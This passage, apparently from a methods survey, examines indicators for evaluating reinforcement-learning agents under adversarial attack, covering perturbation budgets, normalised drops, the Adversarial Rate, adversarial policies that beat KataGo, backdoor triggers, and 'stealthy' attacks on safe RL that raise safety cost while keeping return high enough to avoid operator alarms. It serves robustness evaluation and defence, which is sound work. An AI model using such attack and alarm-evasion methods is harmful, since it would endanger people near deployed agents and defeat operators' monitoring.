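| Timing | When and how often the attacker may interfere | At most five seconds per delivery |

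The attacker's goal should match the indicator. An attack designed to lower the robot's return may make it stop, so the collision rate under that attack understates the rate that an attacker trying to cause collisions could produce.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are white-box (complete), gray-box (partial) and black-box (none), but researchers use them inconsistently. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the system, while others also use it for one who can feed inputs to the policy and observe its outputs. A test report should therefore list what the attacker knew and could access. An attacker with limited knowledge can still train a substitute agent, develop an attack on it and then use that attack on the real agent.

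Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Tampering with rewards affects a fixed policy only if the policy observes them, so it matters mainly during training. Attacks during training can still affect a later test. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car with a backdoor, which drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Ordinary test episodes will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the sticker.

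Most published attacks change the agent's observations, and their budget is usually a limit on the size of the change. For camera images, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, write it as

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon/255,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change to the image at step $t$. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, so $\varepsilon = 8$ lets every pixel change by about 3% of its range. Other attacks limit the overall size of the change instead, using the Euclidean length $\|\delta_t\|_2$.

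The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore mean different budgets. *RoAd-RL* applies the per-input limit to agents with discrete actions and the Euclidean limit to agents with continuous ones. On a task with eight inputs, a per-input limit of 0.05 allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to $0.05\sqrt{8} \approx 0.14$, almost three times the 0.05 that the Euclidean limit allows. The continuous-action agents faced a tighter budget, which may explain part of any advantage they show.

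Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, doubts that direct access to the camera image is realistic, since another driver can influence what a car sees but cannot edit arbitrary pixels. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, keep observation attacks but restrict them. The false observation has to be a possible state of the environment, it should differ from the truth in only a few known components (as if one sensor had failed), and severe interference should be rare within an episode. An unrestricted pixel attack is still a useful stress test, but an operator shouldn't read its result as the risk from passers-by.

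### Indicators from attacked episodes

The clearest design runs each test episode twice from the same starting state and random seed, once without interference (the clean run) and once under attack. Let $J_0$ be the mean clean return and $J_A$ the mean return under attack.

| Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Return under attack | $J_A$ |
| Normalised drop | $(J_0 - J_A)\,/\,(\lvert J_0\rvert + 1)$ |
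| Attack success rate | Episodes that pass when clean and fail under attack, divided by episodes that pass when clean |
| Change of chosen action | Share of decisions where the false observation leads to a different action |
| Time to failure | Mean number of steps before failure, over the episodes that fail |
| Share of steps attacked | Steps with interference divided by all steps |
| Area under the performance-against-budget curve | Mean return over a range of budgets, divided by the clean return |

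Return under attack needs no normalisation and is the right figure for choosing between agents on one task. An agent whose return falls from 250 to 100 loses more than one whose return falls from 90 to 80, but it still collects more reward under attack. A high return can hide harm, though, because some attacks raise both reward and safety cost.

### The normalised drop

Researchers normalise the loss because returns on different tasks have different scales. The drop formula in the table comes from Guo and colleagues, who add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It works well only when clean returns are large and positive. The table shows two invented agents, first with their original returns and then with 100 added to the return of every episode.

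| Agent | Clean return | Return under attack | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 100 | 0.60 |
| B | −1 | −10 | 4.50 |
| A, with 100 added | 350 | 200 | 0.43 |
| B, with 100 added | 99 | 90 | 0.09 |

B seems more than seven times as vulnerable as A with the original returns, but A seems almost five times as vulnerable as B with the bonus. The bonus doesn't change how either agent behaves, because they get it whatever they do. The drop also depends on the units of reward. A fall in return from 0.1 to 0 gives a drop of 0.09, but if the designers multiply all rewards by 1,000, the same fall becomes 100 to 0 and gives a drop of 0.99.

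Guo and colleagues used the formula to evaluate agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Their method, WMAttack, searches automatically for strong settings of known attacks. On 26 Atari games it achieved a mean drop of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for the better of two other search methods. One game, PrivateEye, inflates WMAttack's mean with a drop of 7.146. Without that game, WMAttack's mean is 0.79, still nearly twice the other method's 0.42. A reader might take 1.034 to mean that the agents lost everything, but the median drop over all 26 games is about 0.81.

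When the clean return is non-negative, the drop can exceed 1 only if the return under attack is below −1. Games with negative scores therefore allow larger drops. On PrivateEye, one type of attack produced a drop of −3.286, so the agent scored better under attack than without it.

A drop of zero is also ambiguous. In the game Freeway, every type of attack produced a drop of 0.000, even though the selected attack changed 52% of the agent's actions. The agent probably scored zero even without an attack, so its score could not fall.

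The selected attacks had budgets between $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 26$, depending on the game, so the drops do not show how the games compare under equally strong attacks. WMAttack selects attacks by a combined score that rewards changed actions and penalises long computing times. On a task with a running four-legged robot, it selected an attack with a drop of 0.643 although it had found a slower one with a drop of 0.925. This makes sense for comparing search methods, but a security evaluator should report the worst damage found, however long it took to find.

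The simplest remedy for these problems is to publish $J_0$ and $J_A$ for every task. If an average over tasks is necessary, the evaluator can divide by the distance to a reference policy that acts at random:

$$\frac{J_0 - J_A}{J_0 - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change this ratio. The ratio still becomes unstable when the trained agent is barely better than a random one, but then an attacker has little performance to destroy.

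### Success rates and changed actions

An attack success rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose a delivery robot completes 950 of 1,000 trips without a collision when it is not under attack. Under attack, it collides on 240 of the same trips, including 200 of the 950 that were previously safe. The collision rate under attack is 240/1,000, or 24%. The attack success rate is 200/950, or 21%, because it excludes the trips that had collisions even without the attack. If the attack changed the robot's actions on only 500 of the 950 trips, someone could also report a success rate of 200/500, or 40%.

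The last figure measures only how harmful an attack is once it has changed what the agent does. Bissey and colleagues measure something similar. They attack single decisions in recorded episodes of a strategy game, simulate the rest of the episode only if the agent's action changes enough, and compare the outcome, such as a win or a loss, with that of the unattacked episode. This screening reduces computation, and it can identify the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. To estimate how often the attack works, however, an evaluator has to include in the denominator the attempts that were screened out.

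The share of actions an attack changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, an attack on a simulated walker that only had to stand changed 92% of its actions and caused a drop of 0.149, while an attack on a two-link pendulum changed 33% of its actions and caused a drop of 0.986. Many different actions can keep a walker upright, but a few wrong actions at a critical moment may ruin a pendulum's swing. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the share also depends on how large a difference counts as a change.

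### Time to failure and share of steps attacked

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) measured both of these on agents that solve puzzles in a small grid of rooms. The agents rely on a stream of labels that describe events, such as entering a room with a key in it, and the attacker falsifies or hides some of the labels.

Time to failure is informative only if failures can happen at different times. In two of the three puzzles, an agent fails only by running out of time, so the figure is always 500 steps. In the third, an agent fails by collecting the wrong symbol. With random false labels at half of the steps, 7.1% of episodes failed, after an average of 22.6 steps, compared with 22.3 steps for successful episodes. The agents that failed were evidently following wrong instructions from the false labels as efficiently as they would have followed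 the right ones, rather than getting lost.

Averaging the time to failure over only the failed episodes can also mislead. An attack that causes one crash in 100 trips, ten seconds into the trip, has a shorter average time to failure than an attack that causes 80 crashes, each after a minute. Plotting the share of episodes that have failed by each point in time avoids this problem.

The share of steps attacked is a rough measure of how easy the attack would be to notice. Nodari combines it with the failure rate in an impact score,

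$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt{F}}{\tau + \alpha},$$

where $F$ is the failure rate, $\tau$ is the share of labels falsified and $\alpha = 0.5$. In one puzzle, falsifying 30% of the labels made agents fail in 38.7% of episodes and scored 0.389. Falsifying 50% made them fail in 54.8% and scored 0.370, so the more damaging attack ranks lower. The value of $\alpha$ comes from an assumption, which Nodari calls arbitrary, that falsifying 20% of the labels carries a 50% chance of detection. An operator with no means of detecting false labels would have no reason to discount the second attack. Reporting $F$ and $\tau$ separately lets readers apply their own assumption.

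### The performance-against-budget curve

A result at one budget leaves open what happens at a slightly larger one, so evaluators often test several and plot the return against $\varepsilon$. *RoAd-RL* summarises the curve by its area, relative to an agent that keeps its clean return throughout:

$$A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}\, J(0)} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} J(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

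A value of 1 means no loss on average. The benchmark uses budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. If straight lines join the points, the return at 0.025 gets 40% of the weight and the clean return, at budget 0, gets 5%, so the spacing of the budgets affects the result.

The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and has a return of zero at 0.05 has an area of 0.75, as does an agent that loses about 26% of its return at every budget above zero. The first is the better choice if the operator can keep interference below 0.025, and the second if larger interference is likely.

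In a simulated spacecraft landing, an agent trained with SAC had an area of 0.967 under an attack that computes its change in one step. Under an attack that takes ten smaller steps, the agent's area was 0.590. An evaluator who tried only the one-step attack would have concluded that the agent was nearly immune.

Areas above 1 need an explanation too. A PPO agent on the same task had areas between 1.28 and 1.47 under three attacks, but *RoAd-RL* warns against treating this as genuine robustness. The agent was weak to begin with, and small disturbances sometimes improved its landings. One defence gave it an area of −16.6, so its clean return was probably also close to zero, which magnifies every difference. A negative clean return would be even more misleading, because an agent whose return falls from −100 to −150 at every budget above zero gets an area close to 1.5, as though the attack had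 helped.

In a driving task, another PPO agent scored 1.000 under all three attacks and with every defence, including defences that badly hurt a different agent's performance on the same task. The PPO agent may take much the same action whatever it observes. Measuring how often its action changes would show whether it does.

### The Adversarial Rate

All the indicators so far depend on the attacks somebody tried. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examine the policy's network mathematically instead. They choose a region $X$ of possible inputs and a requirement, such as "do not move towards an obstacle that the sensors detect". The Adversarial Rate is the share of the region in which the network breaks the requirement:

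$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in X : \pi(x) \text{ breaks the requirement}\}}{\mathrm{vol}(X)} \times 100\%.$$

If $X$ is the set of false observations that the attacker's budget allows around a true one, the rate is the share of them that lead the agent to take a forbidden action.

To compute this rate, a program takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, limits on the network's output. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and the calculated limits on the output are −5 and 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but leaves open whether it can exceed 5, because the calculated limits are wider than the true range. The program then splits the input region into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation, which gives tighter limits. It stops when it has classified every box as safe or unsafe, or when the boxes reach a minimum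 size. Adding up the unsafe boxes gives the rate. The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the network, and the basic networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

The first test used 25 agents that moved around a grid with obstacles. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in ordinary testing, and none collided. But their Adversarial Rates, averaged by training run, were between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the researchers started episodes close to the unsafe inputs, between 1.1% and 2.1% ended in a collision.

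The Adversarial Rate gives every input in the region equal weight, however often the agent encounters it, so it is not the probability of failure in ordinary use. At a rate of 0.05%, ordinary testing would have produced about 60 forbidden actions in 120,000 if it had drawn its inputs evenly from the region. The agents produced none, presumably because they seldom visit the unsafe parts. Equal weighting is still reasonable for measuring security, because an attacker can select the input.

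The results were more worrying for agents that steered a simulated wheeled robot using distance sensors. Their Adversarial Rates were between 0.8% and 2.8%. They collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary episodes, but in 17% to 23% of episodes that started near their own unsafe inputs. Four of the agents did not collide more often when they started near the unsafe inputs of a fifth. The unsafe inputs are evidently specific to each trained network rather than to the task, so each training run needs its own analysis.

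### Certified bounds and attacks tried

Let $J^*$ be the return under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. Nobody usually knows $J^*$, but an evaluator can enclose it:

$$L \le J^* \le J_A.$$

The agent's return under any attack that has been tried, $J_A$, is an upper limit on its worst-case return, because the strongest permitted attack does at least as much damage. The lower limit $L$ is a certified bound, which requires a proof covering every permitted attack. For failure rates, a tried attack gives the lower limit and a proof gives the upper limit, so an attack that makes 20% of trips fail shows that the worst-case failure rate is at least 20%.

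For example, suppose the best attack found reduces the robot's delivery rate to 80%, and a proof guarantees at least 55%. The robot then fails a requirement of 85% under attack and meets a requirement of 50%. Whether it meets a requirement of 70% is unknown until someone finds a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

Demontis and colleagues write that white-box tests provide empirical upper bounds on the degradation, but this holds only if the tester uses the strongest possible attack. A poorly designed attack with full knowledge may do less damage than a well-designed one with partial knowledge. Guo and colleagues are more cautious and say their search does not certify robustness.

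An Adversarial Rate of 0% certifies only that each single decision meets the stated requirement. On the grid, avoiding detected obstacles at every step rules out all collisions, so a rate of 0% would prove that the agent cannot collide. On the wheeled robot, the requirements do not cover every way of colliding, so some risk would remain even at 0%.

### Opponents as attackers

An attacker that acts in the same environment as the agent may not need access to the agent's sensors. Gleave describes experiments with simulated humanoid robots in two-player games, such as a penalty shoot-out and a contest in which a runner has to get past a blocker. The agents under attack (the victims) had learned by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. The researchers kept each victim fixed and trained an opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. This took less than 3% as many time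 steps as training the victim.

The adversarial policies reliably beat most of the victims. In two of the three games they never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that made the victim act badly. To check that this worked through what the victim saw and not through physical contact, the researchers replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed value. The blinded victims did worse against normal opponents but far better against the adversarial policies.

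Training the victims further against their attackers made them resistant to those attackers and only slightly worsened their performance against normal opponents. When the researchers then trained new attackers against these victims, the attacks succeeded again. The new blockers tripped the runner, which Gleave takes as a sign that the defended victims had improved.

These victims were arguably not very good, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and during a game it could only make legal moves. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

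The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, called a "cyclic" group, and then captured the whole ring. Without look-ahead search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When it examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of games. With 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72%.

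### Why playing strength did not reveal the weakness

The attackers beat KataGo, but they are bad at Go and lose to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to the best professionals, who lose to KataGo. Because these results form a cycle, no single scale of playing strength can represent them.

A program's average win rate depends on its mix of opponents, just as a robot's collision rate depends on its mix of dry and wet deliveries. Hardly anyone tries to build the cyclic strategy's rings in ordinary games, and in self-play the program plays only itself. If only one game in 10,000 is against a player who uses the strategy, losing all such games lowers the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. An attacker can use the strategy in every game, so the relevant figure is the program's lowest win rate against any opponent.

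Ordinary matches were also unhelpful for judging the rule that blocked the passing trick. The rule removed a weakness that had made KataGo lose 99.9% of its games against the first attacker. But when KataGo with the rule played KataGo without it, and neither used search, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games, so the match showed only a slight loss of strength.

The attackers' weakness against other opponents is useful evidence that they exploit a specific flaw in the victim, because an attacker that beat everybody might simply be a better player. Wang and colleagues also track how much computing the attacker uses for the same reason.

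### Defended Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by adding cyclic positions to the program's training from December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the retrained program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original attacker no longer won any games, but further training raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence of their own. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. They estimate that searching 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play, and all the programs in the table searched more.

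| Program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New strategy without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

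The program that had been through nine rounds beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, so a test against those alone would have made the defence look successful. Repeating the same failure search after retraining can make a repair look successful in the same way. Most of the new attackers used variations of the ring that would be no harder for a human to defend against. Changing the type of neural network did not help either, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play training was the cause.

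A limit such as $\varepsilon$ makes no sense for an opponent who only plays legal moves, so Tseng and colleagues propose measuring security by the computation needed to train an attacker. Training the strategy without rings took 6% of the computation used to train its victim, and training the new cyclic attacker took less than 5%. These percentages are upper limits on the computation an attack requires, because a better-tuned attacker might have needed less.

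## Choosing between reward-based and failure-based indicators

An evaluator who has run these tests usually has both returns and failure counts for each agent. The two measures often rank agents the same way, because a crash tends to reduce reward. When the rankings differ, the right one to follow depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

### What each kind of indicator offers

Returns are convenient because the environment supplies a reward at every step. Nobody has to write a test oracle, and researchers who use the same benchmark can compare their figures directly. Reward can also guide a search for failures if returns fall as a failure comes closer. Every episode also adds information. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, 400 episodes estimate the mean to within about 2 points. If none of those episodes includes a crash, they show only that the crash rate is below about 0.75%,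 with 95% confidence.

A return has the drawback of mixing progress with harm. For the delivery robot, a return of 50 can mean that it delivered safely in 50 seconds, or that it delivered in 30 seconds but hit somebody.

Anyone can understand a failure count such as "the robot hits someone on 2% of trips" without knowing how its designers set the reward. But failures are rare, the count depends on the oracle, and a yes-or-no result ignores severity, so a light touch counts as much as a collision at full speed. Reward can ignore severity too. *A Review of Reward Functions* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes a fixed penalty for any collision as the simplest safety term. Such a penalty treats a near miss like a safe drive. The review mentions impact speed as a way to include severity, and an evaluator can record it as a separate cost.

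Sometimes a failure count is the only option. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker cannot see the victims' rewards. They train bystanders that take no part in the victims' task to make the victims fail. In four StarCraft II battles, the victims' win rate fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. In two driving scenarios, it fell from 100% to 12% and from 72% to 28%. These figures show that the attack works, but they don't measure how much harm it does. The bystanders earn reward for damaging the victims and for delaying them, so a failed drive may be a crash or just a late arrival.

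### The implicit price of a crash

In an invented example, agent A earns a return of 100 in 95 of 100 episodes and crashes with a return of 0 in the other five. Agent B earns 90 in all 100 episodes and never crashes. A has the higher mean return (95 against 90), but B has the lower failure rate (0% against 5%).

If a crash returned $x$ instead of 0, A's mean would be

$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05x = 95 + 0.05x,$$

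which equals B's 90 only when $x = -100$. At any higher value of $x$, A stays ahead. Mean return therefore contains an implicit price for a crash. Here a crash costs A 100 points compared with a normal episode, and it would have to cost 200 for the agents to tie.

The rarer the crashes, the larger the penalty for each one has to be. If A crashes with probability $p$, the means are equal at $x = 100 - 10/p$, which is −900 for a crash rate of 1% and −9,900 for 0.1%.

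Accepting a small risk for better service can be rational, and mean return would lead to the right choice if the reward function weighed the two correctly. But designers often set rewards to make training work. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and found that 13 used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One of the reward functions penalised lane changes, so a car that changed lanes to avoid a pedestrian would lose return. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return separately from the shaped return.

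"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" also proposes a way to check how heavily a reward function penalises crashes. The evaluator finds the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and not driving have the same expected return, and compares it with a risk that people would accept. Under the most cautious reward function that could be analysed this way, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

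The delivery robot's reward fails this check. A robot that stays at the depot for 200 seconds has a return of −200, while one that delivers in 60 seconds and hits somebody has a return of 100 − 60 − 20 = 20, so hitting someone on every trip scores better than staying put. A safe 60-second delivery scores 240 points more than staying at the depot. If the operator would rather have no deliveries than a collision rate above one in 10,000 trips, the collision penalty would have to be about 240 × 10,000 = 2.4 million instead of 20.

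With a penalty that large, however, returns lose their statistical advantage, even if the penalty correctly reflects how bad a collision is. One collision in 1,000 test episodes would lower the mean by 2,400 points, so the mean would depend almost entirely on how many collisions happened to occur.

### How a higher return can mean less safety

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied attacks on agents that have a cost budget. The attacker $\nu$ alters the agent's observations, and $\pi \circ \nu$ stands for the policy acting on the altered observations. Liu and colleagues judge an attack by two differences:

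$$J_E = J_C(\pi \circ \nu) - J_C(\pi), \qquad J_S = J(\pi \circ \nu) - J(\pi).$$

An attack is effective if $J_E$, the added cost, is above zero. It is stealthy if $J_S$, the change in return, is zero or more, because an operator who watches only the return will see no loss.

An attacker can achieve both by maximising the agent's reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest expected return among those within the cost budget. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it has a higher expected return than $\pi^*$. Every tempting policy must exceed the budget, because $\pi^*$ has the highest return of any policy within it. So if an attacker raises the return of $\pi^*$ at all, the agent must be exceeding its budget. For example, if a robot already delivers as fast as the speed limit allows, an attacker can only speed up its deliveries by making it break the limit.

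This argument holds only if the attacker's budget is large enough to raise the return and the agent is optimal. A suboptimal agent could earn more without breaking any rule.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent leaves no safety margin in expected cost if tempting policies exist and the agent may choose at random between policies at the start of each episode. Suppose the cost budget is 5, the agent's current policy has a mean cost of 3, and a tempting policy has a mean cost of 23. Using the tempting policy in one episode out of ten gives a higher return and a mean cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, which is still within the budget, so the current policy isn't optimal.

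### What the attacks did in simulation

The experiments used a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot ("ant"). In the Run tasks, the robots earn reward for covering distance and incur cost for speeding or leaving a marked lane. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for moving around a circle and incur cost for leaving a safe zone that is narrower than the circle. All the agents in the next two tables learned with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost limit of 5. Each figure is a mean over five training runs with 50 episodes each. No input could change by more than 0.05 for the car or 0.025 for the others.

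The results for the car in the Run task show how misleading the return can be:

| Attack on Car-Run | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560.9 | 0.2 |
| Minimise reward | 496.7 | 0.0 |
| Change the action as much as possible | 500.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 552.5 | 16.7 |
| Maximise cost | 624.9 | 184.0 |
| Maximise reward | 625.1 | 184.1 |

The two attacks that lower the return most leave the car perfectly safe, probably because they slow it down. The reward-maximising attack raises the return by 11% and the cost from almost zero to 184 in an episode of 200 steps. Its normalised drop in return would be about −0.11, so the attack would appear to have helped. An evaluator who tried only attacks that reduce reward, and reported only the return, would have missed the danger.

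The cost figure also doesn't show how badly the car was speeding, because each speeding step adds one unit, however far the car exceeds the limit. The return rose by 11%, so the car probably drove only moderately faster than before, but the cost would have been the same if it had doubled its speed.

Across all six tasks, the pattern is less uniform:

| Task | No attack: return | Cost | Maximise cost: return | Cost | Maximise reward: return | Cost |
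|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 | 0.2 | 624.9 | 184.0 | 625.1 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346.1 | 0.0 | 339.6 | 79.0 | 359.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 | 1.3 | 692.9 | 65.6 | 714.4 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 | 1.3 | 248.1 | 38.6 | 296.2 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 | 4.6 | 153.2 | 24.1 | 121.9 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 | 4.5 | 185.9 | 67.4 | 232.4 | 80.6 |

Both attacks raised the mean cost far above the limit in every task. The reward-maximising attack also raised the return in four tasks, but reduced it by a third in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle, losses that an operator would notice.

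Those two results also show that the attack did not maximise reward. The attacker can leave the observations unchanged, so an attack that did maximise reward could never lower the expected return. In practice, the attack relies on a neural network's estimates of future reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its performance depends heavily on the quality of those estimates.

The cost-maximising attack used in practice is also an approximation. In theory, an agent that stays within its budget under the exact attack is safe against every attack of the same size. But on Drone-Run, one agent trained against the approximate attack had a mean cost of 3.0 under that attack and 13.5 under the reward-maximising attack. On Ant-Run, the reward-maximising attack caused nearly twice as much cost as the cost-maximising attack. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and report the higher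 cost.

The proof about unspent budgets does not explain these results either. Without an attack, four of the six agents had mean costs of 1.3 or less, well below the limit of 5. Attackers still made these four unsafe, so a low mean cost does not ensure safety under attack.

Agents trained with algorithms other than PPO-Lagrangian are also vulnerable, to varying degrees. On Car-Run, the cost-maximising attack raised the mean cost to 27 for agents trained with FOCOPS and 23 for those trained with CVPO. For SAC-Lagrangian agents, the mean cost under attack ranged from 42 to 168, depending on a training setting.

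Return and cost can also rank defences differently. SA-PPOL trains the agent to act the same way when its observation changes slightly, while ADV-PPOL trains the agent under attack. On Ant-Run, under the reward-maximising attack, SA-PPOL had a return of 723.5 and a cost of 122.7. The version of ADV-PPOL trained against this attack had a return of 678.7 and a cost of 1.6. Safety is surely more important than return here, which favours ADV-PPOL, but without an attack its return was 15% below that of the undefended agent.

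Cost alone would be an equally poor indicator. A variant of SA-PPOL had zero cost under every attack on Drone-Run, but its return was below 1 because it had learned almost nothing. Liu and colleagues exclude such agents from their ranking by requiring at least 30% of the undefended agent's normal return.

### Whether an operator would notice

Liu and colleagues argue that operators can easily monitor task performance, while safety signals such as collisions may appear only after the harm is done. They count any increase in return as stealthy because operators usually set alarms for poor performance, not for performance that is too good.

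This is convincing for collisions, but less so for the Run tasks, where an independent speedometer would reveal the violation. A two-sided alarm would also catch the attack on the car. The car's normal return had a standard deviation of about 1, and the attack raised the return by 64.

At the same time, the definition is too strict about small losses. The cost-maximising attack on Drone-Run lowered the return by less than 2% while raising the cost from 0 to 79. It does not count as stealthy under the definition, although few operators would react to such a small change. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by allowing a stated loss $\eta_R$. An attack is stealthy if

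$$J(\pi) - J(\pi \circ \nu) \le \eta_R.$$

With a tolerance of 2%, the attack on the drone qualifies.

Liu and colleagues report return and cost separately because subtracting a weighted cost from the return would mean choosing the weight by hand, and the result would be hard to interpret. With separate figures, operators can apply different cost limits to the same results.

### Later attacks on agents with safety constraints

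Zhu and colleagues extend the approach to teams of agents. Their attacker falsifies the observations of a few team members, while the others can adapt to limit the damage. The attacker first searches for actions by the compromised agents that would raise the safety cost even after the rest of the team responds as well as it can, then for false observations that produce those actions. The attack caused higher safety costs than earlier observation attacks while preserving the task reward. Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the added cost, which grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only in proportion to the size of the observation change. This suggests that compromising more agents may be more dangerous than altering observations more strongly, though an attacker may not be able to reach the bound.

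Total cost can mislead when an attack ends episodes early. If each violating step costs one unit, an episode's cost is the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose one attack causes violations at 20% of steps over a full 1,000 steps, for a cost of 200. Another causes violations at 60% of steps but makes the robot fall over, ending the episode after 100 steps with a cost of 60. The second attack is probably worse despite its lower cost. An evaluator should therefore report the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the cost.

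*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports different results on defences from those of Liu and colleagues. Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection, while a regularisation method like that of SA-PPOL reduced the cost under attack. The attacks were different, with no access to the controller's internals, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that neither defence is reliably better.

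Papers in this area now commonly measure both reward and cost. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both to evaluate backdoors in agents with safety constraints. *TCRL* (2026) defends against observation attacks whose changes are linked over time, and aims to keep cost low and reward high under attack.

### Safety violations by high-scoring agents

Reward can be a poor guide to safety even when nobody attacks the agent. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games and checked seven trained agents against each. The properties included general ones, such as not losing a life, and game-specific ones, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. The games and agents were deterministic apart from the starting state, so the researchers ran each agent once from each of 30 starting states. An agent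 satisfied a property only if it never broke it during the 30 runs.

Only 72 (24%) of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. Every agent violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Three of those four were necessary to score at all, such as not missing every pin in Bowling. Yet safety and reward had a correlation of 0.69, which is fairly strong but leaves about half of the variation in safety unexplained. A correlation across agents also doesn't show that any particular agent is safe.

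Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers detected violations. They identified some from the game's score and others from lost lives, which usually reduce the score.

A further experiment gives better evidence that many violations barely reduce the reward. The researchers added a shield that simulates a few steps ahead and blocks actions that would lead to a violation. With a five-step shield, two of the agents satisfied all the properties that need little foresight. But the shielded agents earned only marginally higher rewards on average, and the researchers suggest this is why ordinary training had not removed the violations.

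How worrying is the figure of 24 out of 43? That depends on the oracle, and the researchers call their choice of properties highly subjective. One property counts every failure to bowl a strike as unsafe, which is a demand for near-perfect play and has little to do with harm. The all-or-nothing rule could also hide the difference between one bad run and 30, although most agents did either pass or fail in all 30. (The paper's conclusion says that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, which contradicts its own results.)

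In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) found a similar discrepancy with a different measure. Their "safe rate" is the share of a chosen input region in which the policy's network satisfies a property. Like its counterpart, the Adversarial Rate, it isn't a probability of failure. To save computing time, the method samples inputs from each part of the region to estimate the network's range of outputs there. On a standard aircraft benchmark, the results were within one percentage point of those from a formal verification tool and took about a fifth of the time. But sampling can miss extreme outputs, so a safe rate of 100% doesn't prove that the property holds throughout the region.

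One agent steered a wheeled robot around obstacles without a map. The properties required it to turn away when one obstacle was ahead and another was close to one side. Late in training, the success rate stayed high while the safe rate dropped. The robot had begun to take shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. Choosing by success alone among versions of the agent with similar success rates could therefore have meant deploying one of the less safe ones. A robot arm showed a similar pattern, but in a pole-balancing task the safe rate followed the reward.

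The safe rate was also high at the start of training, when the agents mostly stayed near their starting positions. A high safe rate, like a low cost, therefore needs to be reported with a measure of task success.

### Composite scores

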